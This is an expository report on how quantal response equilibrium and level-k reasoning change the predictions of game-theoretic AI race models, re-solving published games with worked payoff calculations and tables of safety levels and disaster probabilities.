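# Quantal response and level-k reasoning in AI race models

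## AI race models and what Nash equilibrium assumes

An AI race model is a game-theoretic model in which companies or states compete to be first to some powerful form of AI and decide how much safety to give up for speed. Researchers use these models to work out when competition would push developers into risks that all of them would rather avoid. To get predictions from a game, researchers also need a rule for how the players choose. The standard rule is Nash equilibrium, under which every player does the best it can against rivals whose behaviour it has foreseen correctly.

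Experimental economists have two well-known alternatives to Nash equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes, but they make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. In level-k reasoning, players think a limited number of steps about what their rivals will do, then act on the result. An AI race is a very unfamiliar game, and *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveys experiments in which both methods often predict people's first attempts at unfamiliar games better than equilibrium does.

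### What a race model contains

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model a typical race between two development teams over a number of rounds. In each round, a team plays either Safe, which costs money and limits its speed to 1, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and allows a higher speed s. The teams earn a little from their AI products during the race and share that income in proportion to speed. The first team to reach the goal wins a large prize, and teams that arrive together split it. The risk of disaster grows with the number of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe. If a disaster happens, the winner loses all its gains.

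The design goes back to *To regulate or not* (2019). *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) includes a chance that customers find out about unsafe work and refuse the product. It also separates short races from very long ones. In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else, and the concern is that developers will take too little care. In a very long race, income from each round matters most, and at some low levels of risk developers are more careful than the collective good requires.

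Some models are much less detailed. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each of two rival economies has a payoff equal to its own AI capability minus some multiple of the other's, with no term for disaster. Safety work slows capability growth, so in the Nash equilibrium both economies cut it to the minimum.

### The reference game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed a race for paid online volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and published the payoffs of a simplified version, which this report calls the reference game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces the full race with language models as players and extends it to more than two companies.

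The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a one in five chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. In each round, each player earns 1 if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If their choices differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player earns 0.6. A player also advances 1.5 steps in a round by choosing Unsafe and 1 step by choosing Safe. The player further ahead at the end receives 100, and tied players receive 50 each. A player who wins or ties then risks a setback that wipes out its whole payoff. The chance of a setback is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe.

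In the reference game a player has only two options, to play Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. A winner who always played Unsafe therefore faces the full maximum, which is the setback risk p. The row player's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 | 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 |
| Unsafe | (100 + 9 × 2.4)(1 − p) = 121.6(1 − p) | (50 + 9 × 2)(1 − p) = 68(1 − p) |

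Much of what follows depends on the 5.4. A Safe player who meets an Unsafe one always loses the race, and if the winner then has a setback, the prize disappears instead of going to the Safe player.

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what a player believes the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. We can find the equilibria here by fixing the rival's action and comparing the two entries in that column.

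If the rival plays Safe, a player gets a payoff of 59 from Safe and 121.6(1 − p) from Unsafe. These are equal when 1 − p = 59/121.6 ≈ 0.485, or p ≈ 0.515. Below that risk the best response is Unsafe, and above it the best response is Safe.

If the rival plays Unsafe, Safe yields 5.4 and Unsafe yields 68(1 − p). These are equal when 1 − p = 5.4/68 ≈ 0.079, or p ≈ 0.921. A player therefore does better by playing Safe and letting the rival win only if the probability of ruin is above about 92%.

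For p below 0.515, then, Unsafe is the best response to either action, and mutual Unsafe is the only equilibrium. For p above 0.921 Safe is the best response to either action, and mutual Safe is the only equilibrium. Between those values the best response is to do whatever the rival does, so mutual Safe and mutual Unsafe are both equilibria. At p = 0.6, for example, a player facing Safe earns 59 by matching it and 48.6 by racing, while a player facing Unsafe earns 27.2 by matching it and 5.4 by holding back. (Fernández Domingos and Han derive these thresholds for the two fixed plans only; the picture changes once players can copy each other's last move.)

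The middle range also contains an equilibrium in which both players randomise. If a rival chooses Safe with probability x, the expected payoff is 5.4 + 53.6x from Safe and (1 − p)(68 + 53.6x) from Unsafe. At p = 0.6 the two are equal when x ≈ 0.68. Fernández Domingos and Han do not report this figure, but it follows from their payoffs. It is more useful as a tipping point than as a forecast. A player should choose Safe if they put the chance of a Safe rival above 68%, and Unsafe if they put it lower.

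### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and risk dominance

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Defecting here means playing Unsafe. Two Safe players get 59 each and two Unsafe players get 68(1 − p) each, which is less than 59 once p passes about 0.132. The reference game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is between 0.132 and 0.515. When p is lower, both players do better if they both play Unsafe than if they both play Safe, a case game theorists call Deadlock.

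In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Each hunter would choose the stag if sure that the other would too, but may not be sure. The reference game has this form between 0.515 and 0.921, with mutual Safe corresponding to hunting the stag together.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to play Safe won't hold without enforcement, because each side would break it even if it trusted the other. In a stag hunt, credible assurance that the other side will play Safe is enough. A 2026 blog post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues on these grounds that an agreement not to build superintelligence is more feasible than people suppose. In its model, loss of control ruins both sides, and if that outcome is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt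 once the risk reaches 10%. The reference game puts the boundary at 51.5% because a setback there only wipes out the winner's earnings. That figure depends on how the game counts losses and is not an estimate for real labs.

When there are two equilibria, risk dominance is one way to weigh them for a player who has no idea what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that earns more against a rival who chooses each action half the time. Against that rival, Safe earns (59 + 5.4)/2 = 32.2 and Unsafe earns (121.6 + 68)(1 − p)/2 = 94.8(1 − p). The two are equal at p ≈ 0.660. This threshold is also a new calculation from the published payoffs.

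| Setback risk p | Pure Nash equilibria | Type of game | Risk-dominant action |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.132 | mutual Unsafe | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 0.132 to 0.515 | mutual Unsafe | prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 0.515 to 0.660 | mutual Safe, mutual Unsafe | stag hunt | Unsafe |
| 0.660 to 0.921 | mutual Safe, mutual Unsafe | stag hunt | Safe |
| above 0.921 | mutual Safe | Safe always better | Safe |

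In the row from 0.515 to 0.660, mutual Safe is an equilibrium and gives both players a higher payoff, but a player facing complete uncertainty should still race.

Han and colleagues make the same comparison using a different model. In their model, a large population of developers imitates whoever is doing well, and the risk-dominant strategy is more likely to take over. When the prize is large, Unsafe takes over at any disaster risk below 1 − 1/(3s), even though Safe is collectively better from 1 − 1/s upward. With s = 1.5, Unsafe therefore takes over despite being collectively worse at risks from about 0.33 to 0.78. The corresponding range in the reference game is 0.132 to 0.660. The ranges differ mainly because unsafe teams in the older model finish sooner and so collect more prize per round, whereas time passes at the same pace for everyone in the reference game.

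### Two assumptions in one

Nash equilibrium makes two assumptions about players. The first, perfect optimisation, is that a player always picks the best action given its beliefs, however slim the advantage. The second, correct beliefs, is that each player expects the others to do what they actually do. Crawford and colleagues describe equilibrium similarly, as rationality plus an assumption of "rational expectations".

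How much each assumption matters depends on the risk. Below p = 0.515, Unsafe is better against either action, so a player could be entirely wrong about its rival and still choose the equilibrium action. The same holds in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, where no belief about the other economy makes safety worth its cost. Perfect optimisation can still matter, because the equilibrium can depend on players always responding to small differences in payoff. At p = 0.5, a player facing a Safe rival earns 60.8 from Unsafe and 59 from Safe, and a Nash player chooses Unsafe every time for a gain of 3%.

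In the middle range, the outcome depends mostly on what each player expects the other to do. Suppose Ann and Bob are both flawless optimisers and p = 0.6. Ann plays Safe because she expects Bob to, and Bob plays Unsafe because he expects Ann to. Ann ends up with 5.4 and Bob with an expected 48.6. Neither miscalculated, but both expectations were wrong, and the result is not a Nash equilibrium.

Quantal response equilibrium drops the assumption that players optimise perfectly but keeps the assumption that their beliefs are correct, so players make mistakes and know how often others make them. In level-k reasoning, players instead choose the best response to a simplified picture of their rivals, which may well be wrong. Noise should therefore matter where payoffs are close together, and limited reasoning where the right action depends on what the rival does.

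### When players might reach a Nash equilibrium

Common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for Nash play, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). Players have this common knowledge when they are all rational, all know that they are, all know that they know it, and so on without end. People often defend Nash equilibrium by assuming it, which the entry treats as a misconception. Common knowledge of rationality is not sufficient because two players can each regard the other as perfectly rational, explain the move they expect from the other by a further belief, explain that belief by another, and so on, without ever having to agree.

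*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives sufficient conditions for equilibrium in terms of what the players know. Its first observation is almost trivial. If each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others are choosing, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. If two players are unsure of each other's choices, their expectations still form an equilibrium provided that each knows the payoffs, knows that both are rational and knows what the other expects. With three or more players, the result also requires that the players started from the same prior beliefs and that their expectations are common knowledge. Critics of Nash equilibrium have asked for decades how a player could come to know a rival's choice or expectations before the rival has moved.

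Players can reach equilibrium more easily through experience. Crawford and colleagues report that people who have played enough similar games tend strongly to converge on equilibrium. The blog post *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* traces the idea to Nash, who imagined large populations whose members needed no deep reasoning and only gathered evidence about which strategies did well. Experience alone does not determine which equilibrium a population reaches. If its members learn the reference game at p = 0.6 by copying successful strategies, they all end up playing Safe only if more than about 68% of them start out playing Safe.

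AI labs fit these conditions poorly. There are too few of them to resemble a population, and their most important decisions, such as whether to hold back a system near the end of the race, are rare and never recur in the same circumstances. No lab has seen a previous race end or who won the prize. The labs also disagree about the payoffs. In the experiment, the instructions tell both players the maximum risk. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports that, among the heads of real labs, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the danger of an AI takeover at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero".

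Nash equilibrium is more plausible for AI labs because they release models repeatedly, watch each other closely, and can afford good advice. But advice helps less than it seems to, because, as Crawford and colleagues point out, even players who hire consultants need to know that everyone else will follow equilibrium logic too. A better defence of Nash equilibrium is that it assumes little when risk is low. If racing is the best response to anything other labs do, a lab only has to be competent to find it. The assumption is most doubtful in the stag-hunt range, where labs have to guess correctly what the others will do.

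### An almost empty literature

As of December 2026, no published paper appears to solve an AI race model under the name of quantal response equilibrium or level-k. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026) uses a cognitive hierarchy, a relative of level-k in which players respond to a mixture of less sophisticated rivals, but it studies the defence of computer networks. Its defender reasons one step ahead of an attacker that adapts without thinking strategically. Fernández Domingos and Han, whose work is closer to AI races, fit their data with a model of imperfect imitation, and the best fit is very noisy. Players in that model copy success without forming beliefs about anyone, so its resting points are not quantal response equilibria. Predictions for AI races under either method therefore have to come from new calculations on published payoffs. The reference game is small enough that a reader can check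 these calculations with a pocket calculator.

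## Quantal response equilibrium, or noisy best responses

People who are asked which of two lights is brighter rarely get it wrong when the difference is large, but their answers become closer to random guesses as the difference shrinks. Psychologists built models of choice on this pattern, and *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) applied the idea to games, with expected payoff in place of brightness. Each player is more likely to choose an action the higher its expected payoff, and assumes that the other players choose in the same way. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player responds noisily to the probabilities with which they expect the others to choose each action, and those expectations are correct.

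### The logit formula

Most applications use one particular rule for the noise, the logit rule. Take a symmetric game in which each of two players chooses Safe or Unsafe. Let x be the probability that a player chooses Safe, and let D(x) be the expected payoff of Safe minus that of Unsafe against a rival who chooses Safe with probability x. A symmetric logit equilibrium is any x that satisfies

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−λD(x)))

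The precision λ sets how strongly choices follow payoff differences. The odds of Safe against Unsafe are exp(λD(x)) to 1, so they are even when the two actions earn the same, whatever λ is. Each time the advantage of one action grows by 1/λ payoff units, the odds in its favour multiply by about 2.7. At λ = 0.01 that takes 100 units, the entire prize in the reference game, and at λ = 0.1 it takes 10.

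The probability x appears on both sides of the equation because what a player does, on the left, depends on what the player expects of the rival, on the right. A solution is therefore a fixed point, a value of x for which the formula gives back the same value. Algebra won't usually isolate x, but we can guess a value, put it into the right-hand side, and feed the answer back in until it stops changing. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, instead suggest listing candidate values of x in one spreadsheet column and the formula's answers in the next. Every row where the two agree is an equilibrium, so this method also finds any equilibria that a single run of guesses would miss.

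### The reference game at 10% risk

Suppose the setback risk p is 0.1. Two Safe players earn 59 each, and two Unsafe players earn 61.2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player expects 109.44 and the Safe player 5.4. Unsafe is better by at least 50 units whatever the rival does, so neither player chooses Safe in Nash equilibrium. The expected payoff from Safe minus that from Unsafe is D(x) = 5.36x − 55.8, where x is the probability that the rival plays Safe.

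With λ = 0.05 and a starting guess of x = 0.5, D is −53.12 and the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(2.656)), or about 0.066. Against a rival who plays Safe 6.6% of the time, D is −55.45 and the formula gives 0.059. Another round gives the same figure to three decimal places, so the equilibrium share of Safe is about 6%. The table shows the results of the same calculation for other values of λ. All its figures are new calculations from the payoffs that Fernández Domingos and Han published.

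| Precision λ (per payoff unit) | Safe after one step from 50% | Safe after two steps | Equilibrium share of Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 37.0% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| 0.02 | 25.7% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| 0.05 | 6.6% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.49% | 0.38% | 0.38% |

At λ = 0.01, at least one of the two players chooses Safe in about 60% of races. These errors lower each player's expected payoff only from 61.2 to 59.1, because most of what a Safe player gives up goes to the rival.

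The calculation converges quickly because D hardly depends on x. A player at 10% risk has nearly the same incentive to race whether or not the rival makes mistakes. The dependence grows with risk, since the coefficient on x is 53.6p.

In some games, noisy best responses lead to prices far from the Nash equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues describe an experiment in which two sellers each choose a price between 60 and 160. The lower-priced seller sells one unit, while the higher-priced seller has to match the lower price and sells less. Undercutting is always profitable, so the Nash price is 60 however small the penalty for charging more. But the average price was 121 when the higher-priced seller sold 0.8 of a unit, and about 69 when it sold only 0.2. QRE predicted 128 and 78, using a value of λ that the experimenters had estimated from a different game. Since 60 is the lowest price allowed,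 errors can only raise prices from there, and a seller who expects the other to charge more has reason to charge more too.

This is good evidence for QRE because nobody tuned λ to fit these prices. The same primer warns that there is no general reason to expect a value of λ from one experiment to work in another.

### From random choice to best response

When λ = 0, payoffs have no influence, and a player chooses each of two actions half the time. As λ rises towards infinity, the probability that the player chooses the better action approaches 1. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that the logit equilibria then approach Nash equilibria, though a game may have other Nash equilibria that they never approach.

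The principal branch is the continuous path of equilibria that starts from random choice. In the reference game at 10% risk it is the only path. It starts at 50% Safe and falls through 37%, 6% and 0.4% towards zero as λ rises. Other games have additional paths. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, explain that the number of equilibria is odd at almost any λ, and that each extra path connects two Nash equilibria. Both ends of an extra path lie at infinite λ, so the path must turn back at some lowest λ, below which its equilibria don't exist.

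Researchers often study only the principal branch, partly because its starting point is known and partly because very noisy behaviour tends to lie on it. In nearly every game this branch ends at a single Nash equilibrium, and Friedman and Mauersberger (2022) worked out which one for coordination games with two players and two actions.

Repeatedly feeding answers back into the formula converges when λ is small, but Bland and Turocy caution that it need not converge in general. In the reference game it always converges, because a Safe rival never makes Safe less attractive. If there are several equilibria, the first guess determines which one this method finds. The software package Gambit instead follows the principal branch. It steps along the curve, predicts the next equilibrium, and corrects the prediction before stepping again.

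### Mistakes, or payoffs the modeller cannot see

A company that plays Safe at 10% risk may have made a mistake, or its managers may care about safety in a way that the payoff table leaves out. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that the same mathematics covers both cases. They add a random amount, known only to the player, to the payoff of each action, and the player picks the action with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent and follow the extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the logit formula. The random amounts can represent errors of perception, or real differences in envy, altruism or attitude to risk.

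If the noise terms represent real preferences, no player is making a mistake. Each player optimises perfectly given what it knows, and the QRE is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game with private information. The difference matters for policy because better analysis would correct mistakes but would not change the decision of a company that chose Safe on purpose. In the reference game at 10% risk, correcting mistakes would produce more racing.

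The second reading requires large hidden preferences when λ is low. Under the logit rule, the hidden part of the difference between Safe and Unsafe has a standard deviation of about 1.81/λ, which is 18 payoff units at λ = 0.1 and 181, nearly twice the prize, at λ = 0.01. In the experiment, 181 units were worth £3.62, and some volunteers would plausibly give up that much rather than press a button marked "Unsafe". For a company, λ = 0.01 would mean that the payoff table left out most of what the company cares about.

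### Why λ needs a unit

Because the formula multiplies λ by a payoff difference, doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as doubling λ. Doubling the payoffs doesn't change the Nash prediction, but in the reference game with λ = 0.01 it lowers the share of Safe from 37% to 25%, the figure in the table for λ = 0.02.

A value of λ is therefore meaningless without the unit of payoff. In the experiment, 100 points were worth £2, so a precision of 0.01 per point is a precision of 0.5 per pound. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, make the same point about language models and decline to interpret their fitted values as measures of rationality. Anyone choosing a λ for an AI lab would first have to specify the value of winning the race and the unit used to measure it.

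The logit formula also assumes that people choose more carefully as the stakes rise, and by a fixed rule, which may not be true. An older rule from the psychologist Duncan Luce makes the probability of an action proportional to its payoff, or to a power of it. Under Luce's rule, doubling all payoffs leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding the same bonus to every payoff does change them, though it has no effect under the logit rule. Luce's rule also does not work when payoffs are negative. In its simplest form, it gives a Safe share of 17.5% in the reference game at 10% risk, which is another new calculation from the published payoffs.

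### What survives a change of formula

The logit rule can give 37% or 6% and Luce's rule gives 17.5%, which raises the question of whether QRE rules anything out. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok argued that in its most general form it doesn't, because suitably chosen noise can explain any behaviour in any game. Suppose two options are worth 1 and 2, and hidden noise adds 2 to the worse option 90% of the time and subtracts 18 from it the other 10%. The noise averages zero, yet the player picks the worse option 90% of the time.

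Goeree and colleagues answered in 2005 by putting conditions directly on the choice probabilities. Every action must have some chance of being chosen (interiority), and the probabilities must not jump when payoffs change slightly (continuity). Raising one action's payoff while the others stay fixed must raise that action's probability (responsiveness), and an action with a higher expected payoff must be more likely than one with a lower expected payoff (monotonicity). They call an equilibrium that meets all four conditions a regular QRE. The logit rule meets them, but the hidden-bonus example violates monotonicity.

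In the reference game, Unsafe earns more than Safe against any rival whenever the setback risk is below 0.515, so monotonicity puts the share of Safe below 50% in any regular QRE. This is a weak prediction because, according to the 2018 primer, QRE can explain any rate of cooperation below one half in a prisoner's dilemma.

QRE is easier to refute when one λ has to fit several versions of a game. A new calculation from the same payoffs shows that, at λ = 0.05, the share of Safe should rise from 6% at a setback risk of 0.1 to 25% at a risk of 0.5. Nash equilibrium predicts zero at both risks. A population that played Safe equally often at both risks, or less often at the higher one, would contradict QRE with a common λ.

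### Races with more than one decision

So far each player has made a single choice for the whole race. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extends the method to games with a sequence of moves. Its agent quantal response equilibrium treats each decision a player makes as if a separate agent made it, with fresh noise each time. Each agent takes into account the mistakes that may follow, including the same player's.

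Their best-known example is the centipede game. Two players take turns, and each can take the larger share of the money or pass. Each pass doubles both shares and swaps who would get the larger one. In a four-move version, the first player can start by taking 40 cents and leaving the other 10. If both players always pass, the first player ends up with $6.40 and the second with $1.60. But the second player does better by taking $3.20 at the last move, so the first player should take just before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier move. In every Nash equilibrium the first player takes immediately, but in the experiment only 7% did.

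The 2018 primer solves this game with a version of Luce's rule, because payoffs double so often that the logit rule would make the late movers implausibly precise. The calculation starts at the end:

- At the last move the second player takes with a probability of 69%.
- At the move before, passing is therefore worth 0.69 × 80 + 0.31 × 640, or about 253 cents, to the first player. Taking is worth 160, so the first player usually passes and takes only 37% of the time.
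- Going back further gives 27% for the second move and 16% for the first.

The observed rates, from the first move to the last, were 7%, 38%, 64% and 75%. The model predicts the rising pattern but is far off at the third move. It still shows why players might have a reason to pass without assuming that they are generous. McKelvey and Palfrey, using the logit rule, also found that noise could explain behaviour in this game that earlier work had attributed to altruism.

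The centipede game also shows that greater precision doesn't always bring play closer to Nash equilibrium. As precision rises from zero, the chance of taking at the first move falls below one half before it climbs to 1. This happens because the value of passing depends on how often others err, and it can't happen to a player whose payoffs are fixed. Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, prove, for example, that a defender dividing a budget between two sites picks the best division at least as often when precision is higher.

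In an AI race, the agent version can give very different answers from the fixed-plan version at the same λ. Imagine a player half a step behind a rival who is certain to play Unsafe until the end. The player can't catch up, and losers face no setback, so the only thing left to play for is income from each round, 2 for Unsafe and 0.6 for Safe. At λ = 0.05 a gap of 1.4 gives a 48% chance of Safe, compared with 6% when the player commits to one plan for the whole race. (This is a new calculation too. In a full equilibrium the rival would sometimes slip, which would give the trailing player more reason to race.)

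Modellers therefore have to decide whether to treat a lab's strategy for several years as one decision or each release as a separate decision. Nash equilibrium often gives the same answer either way. Modelling each release separately also makes the game much harder to solve. Computing logit QRE directly in sequential games is generally intractable, so Hou (2026) proposes a reformulation in *Selecting Normal-Form Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*.

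### Trembles and imitation

Game theorists modeled mistakes long before QRE, but they used them to choose among Nash equilibria. In Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection, players occasionally choose the wrong action by accident. The theorist then lets the chance of an accident shrink to zero and keeps only the Nash equilibria that survive. In Roger Myerson's later version, mistakes that lower a player's payoff more are much rarer, but the chance of any mistake still shrinks to zero. In the reference game at 10% risk, both methods leave only the equilibrium in which both players always choose Unsafe. QRE keeps the mistakes, so its predictions usually aren't Nash equilibria.

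Some early studies of experimental data instead used trembles of a fixed size. A fixed 6% tremble would produce 6% Safe play at setback risks of both 0.1 and 0.5, whereas the logit rule with λ = 0.05 gives 6% and 25%. Some accidents look more like fixed trembles. In an interview for the Russell Sage Foundation's *Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Limitations of Game Theory*, Palfrey illustrates error with a rogue colonel who launches a missile despite every protection. If the chance of such a launch doesn't depend on what the country stands to lose, the logit formula describes it badly.

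The parameter β in evolutionary race models is even easier to confuse with λ. In the imitation model of Fernández Domingos and Han, one player copies another with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)), where β is called the intensity of selection. This formula has the same shape as the logit rule, but it describes a single act of imitation rather than a choice based on beliefs about a rival.

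β and λ have very different effects, even at the same value. In a population of 100 players who use only the two fixed plans at 10% risk, with β = 0.01 and new strategies appearing only very rarely, everyone plays Unsafe practically all the time. The odds against finding everyone Safe are about e⁵³ to 1, by a new calculation from the published payoffs. Under QRE with λ = 0.01, each player chooses Safe 37% of the time. The results differ because a payoff advantage makes a strategy only slightly more likely to be copied each time, but this effect accumulates as one player after another switches.

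Fernández Domingos and Han's best fit to their experiment has β = 0.01, but it also has players switching strategy at random 5% of the time and includes strategies that copy the rival's last move. Much of the noise comes from those random switches, which QRE doesn't include, so their estimate of β can't be used as an estimate of λ.

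## Level-k reasoning, or a limited number of steps

Suppose everyone in a room writes down a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others have all worked that out, the best guess is 22, and if they have worked that out too, it is 15. This reasoning stops only at 0, the Nash equilibrium, which people playing for the first time hardly ever choose.

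In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran this game with groups of 15 to 18 people for a prize of about $13. In the two-thirds version, the average first guess was 36.7 and nobody guessed 0. Nearly half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and at most a tenth were near 15 or lower. Two thirds of the average was about 24, so a player who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have lost to one who stopped after two steps.

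### Levels and steps

Level-k reasoning turns this pattern into a theory. A level-0 player doesn't think about rivals, and the modeller has to assume what such a player does. In the guessing game, a level-0 player picks at random or picks 50 because it stands out. A level-k player chooses the best response to the belief that all rivals are level k−1, so level 1 responds to level 0 and level 2 responds to level 1. The idea goes back to Nagel, to Stahl and Wilson's *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (1994), and to *On Players′ Models of Other Players* (1995), which sorts people into types partly by how they picture the other players.

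A level-2 player believes that everyone else stops at level 1, which is implausible for a large group. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, let players expect a mixture of levels instead. In a cognitive hierarchy, a player who takes k steps best-responds to a population of players who take from 0 to k−1 steps. The player correctly estimates the relative numbers of these simpler players but overlooks anyone who takes k or more steps. Camerer and colleagues assume that the number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts that depends only on its average, and they suggest an average of about 1.5 for many games. With that average, 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one and 25% take two.

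Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, calculate that a two-step player then believes 40% of the others take no steps and 60% take one. That group's average guess is 40, so the two-step player guesses about 27, compared with 22 for a level-2 player. In a cognitive hierarchy, players' beliefs about the population become more accurate as they take more steps, whereas in level-k they become less accurate, since a level-6 player believes that everybody else is level 5.

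### Mistaken beliefs, faultless choices

Unlike players in quantal response equilibrium, level-k players always make the best choice given their beliefs, but those beliefs are usually wrong. In the reference game at 10% setback risk, every player from level 1 upwards plays Unsafe, whereas quantal response predicted some Safe play.

Level-k also requires less reasoning from players. They start from level-0 and take a fixed number of steps, whereas a quantal response equilibrium requires beliefs and choices to be consistent with each other. Crawford and colleagues doubt that people can find such an equilibrium in their heads. They also cite newspaper versions of the guessing game with more than 7,500 volunteers, in which guesses clustered at the numbers level-k predicts for one, two and three steps. Noisy best responses would spread guesses out, and Crawford and colleagues conclude that no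 reasonable form of noise would produce those clusters. Researchers who fit level-k to data usually add some noise as well, so the two methods differ less in practice than in theory.

People may reason only a few steps because they expect others to stop early, not because their intelligence is limited. Crawford and colleagues think this is the main reason, though they call the evidence inconclusive. A lab with excellent strategists could therefore behave like a level-1 player if it thought its rivals had no strategy.

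The reference game is poorly suited to showing how many steps of reasoning players take. Below a setback risk of 0.515, levels 1, 2 and 10 all play Unsafe, and where there are two equilibria, all higher levels do the same as level 1. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that actions reveal a player's level only if each level leads to a different action. Telling the levels apart therefore requires a race with finer choices than Safe and Unsafe.

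### A race with a choice of safety level

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the earliest AI race models. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

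The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. The remaining parameter is enmity, e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the winner's expected payoff as its own safety level, and each loser's as 1 − e times that level. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

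In the simplest version, teams choose their safety before they know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to reality, since organisations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. Suppose all teams have the same safety s and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, or

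s = μ/(en)

and teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, Nash safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The model is best known for the result that information makes the race more dangerous. With the same parameters, the published formulas give a 67% chance of disaster both when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows every other team's as well.

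### Re-solving the race by level-k

Armstrong and colleagues solved their race model only for Nash equilibrium. The level-k results below are new calculations from the published payoffs, for two teams with no information about capability, μ = 1 and e = 1.

A team that chooses safety s against a rival with safety t earns s times its chance of winning. If s is higher than t, the team wins only if its capability exceeds the rival's by more than s − t, which has probability (1 − s + t)²/2. The product s(1 − s + t)²/2 is largest at s = (1 + t)/3, which is the best response when t is at most 0.5. When t is above 0.5, the best response is to choose less safety than the rival, at s = (√(6 + a²) − 2a)/3, where a = 1 − t. Both formulas give 0.5 at t = 0.5, which matches the published equilibrium.

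We calculate each level's safety by putting the previous level's safety into whichever formula applies. If level-0 takes no precautions, the formula is s(k+1) = (1 + s(k))/3 at every level. The figure in brackets is the chance of disaster when both teams are at that level.

| Assumed level-0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully safe (s = 1) | 0.82 (18%) | 0.70 (30%) | 0.62 (38%) | 0.57 (43%) |
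| Random, every s equally likely | 0.59 (41%) | 0.55 (45%) | 0.53 (47%) | 0.52 (48%) |
| Fully reckless (s = 0) | 0.33 (67%) | 0.44 (56%) | 0.48 (52%) | 0.49 (51%) |

A team that expects a fully safe rival cuts its own safety to 0.82 and expects to win two races out of three. If the other team reasons the same way, each wins half the time, and both do better than in Nash equilibrium because disasters are rarer. A team that expects a reckless rival gives up two thirds of its safety for speed but keeps the rest, because winning is worthless if disaster is certain.

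Limited reasoning can therefore make the predicted race much safer than in Nash equilibrium, or more dangerous, depending entirely on the level-0 behavior assumed. A safer rival always makes a team choose more safety, so safety stays on the same side of the Nash level of 0.5 as it started. Extra steps of reasoning only shrink the gap, and they shrink it faster from below. After three steps, teams that started below are within 0.02 of Nash safety, while those that started above are still 0.12 above it. For level-1 teams, replacing a safe level-0 with a reckless one raises the chance of disaster by 49 percentage points, nearly three times the effect of information in the original model.

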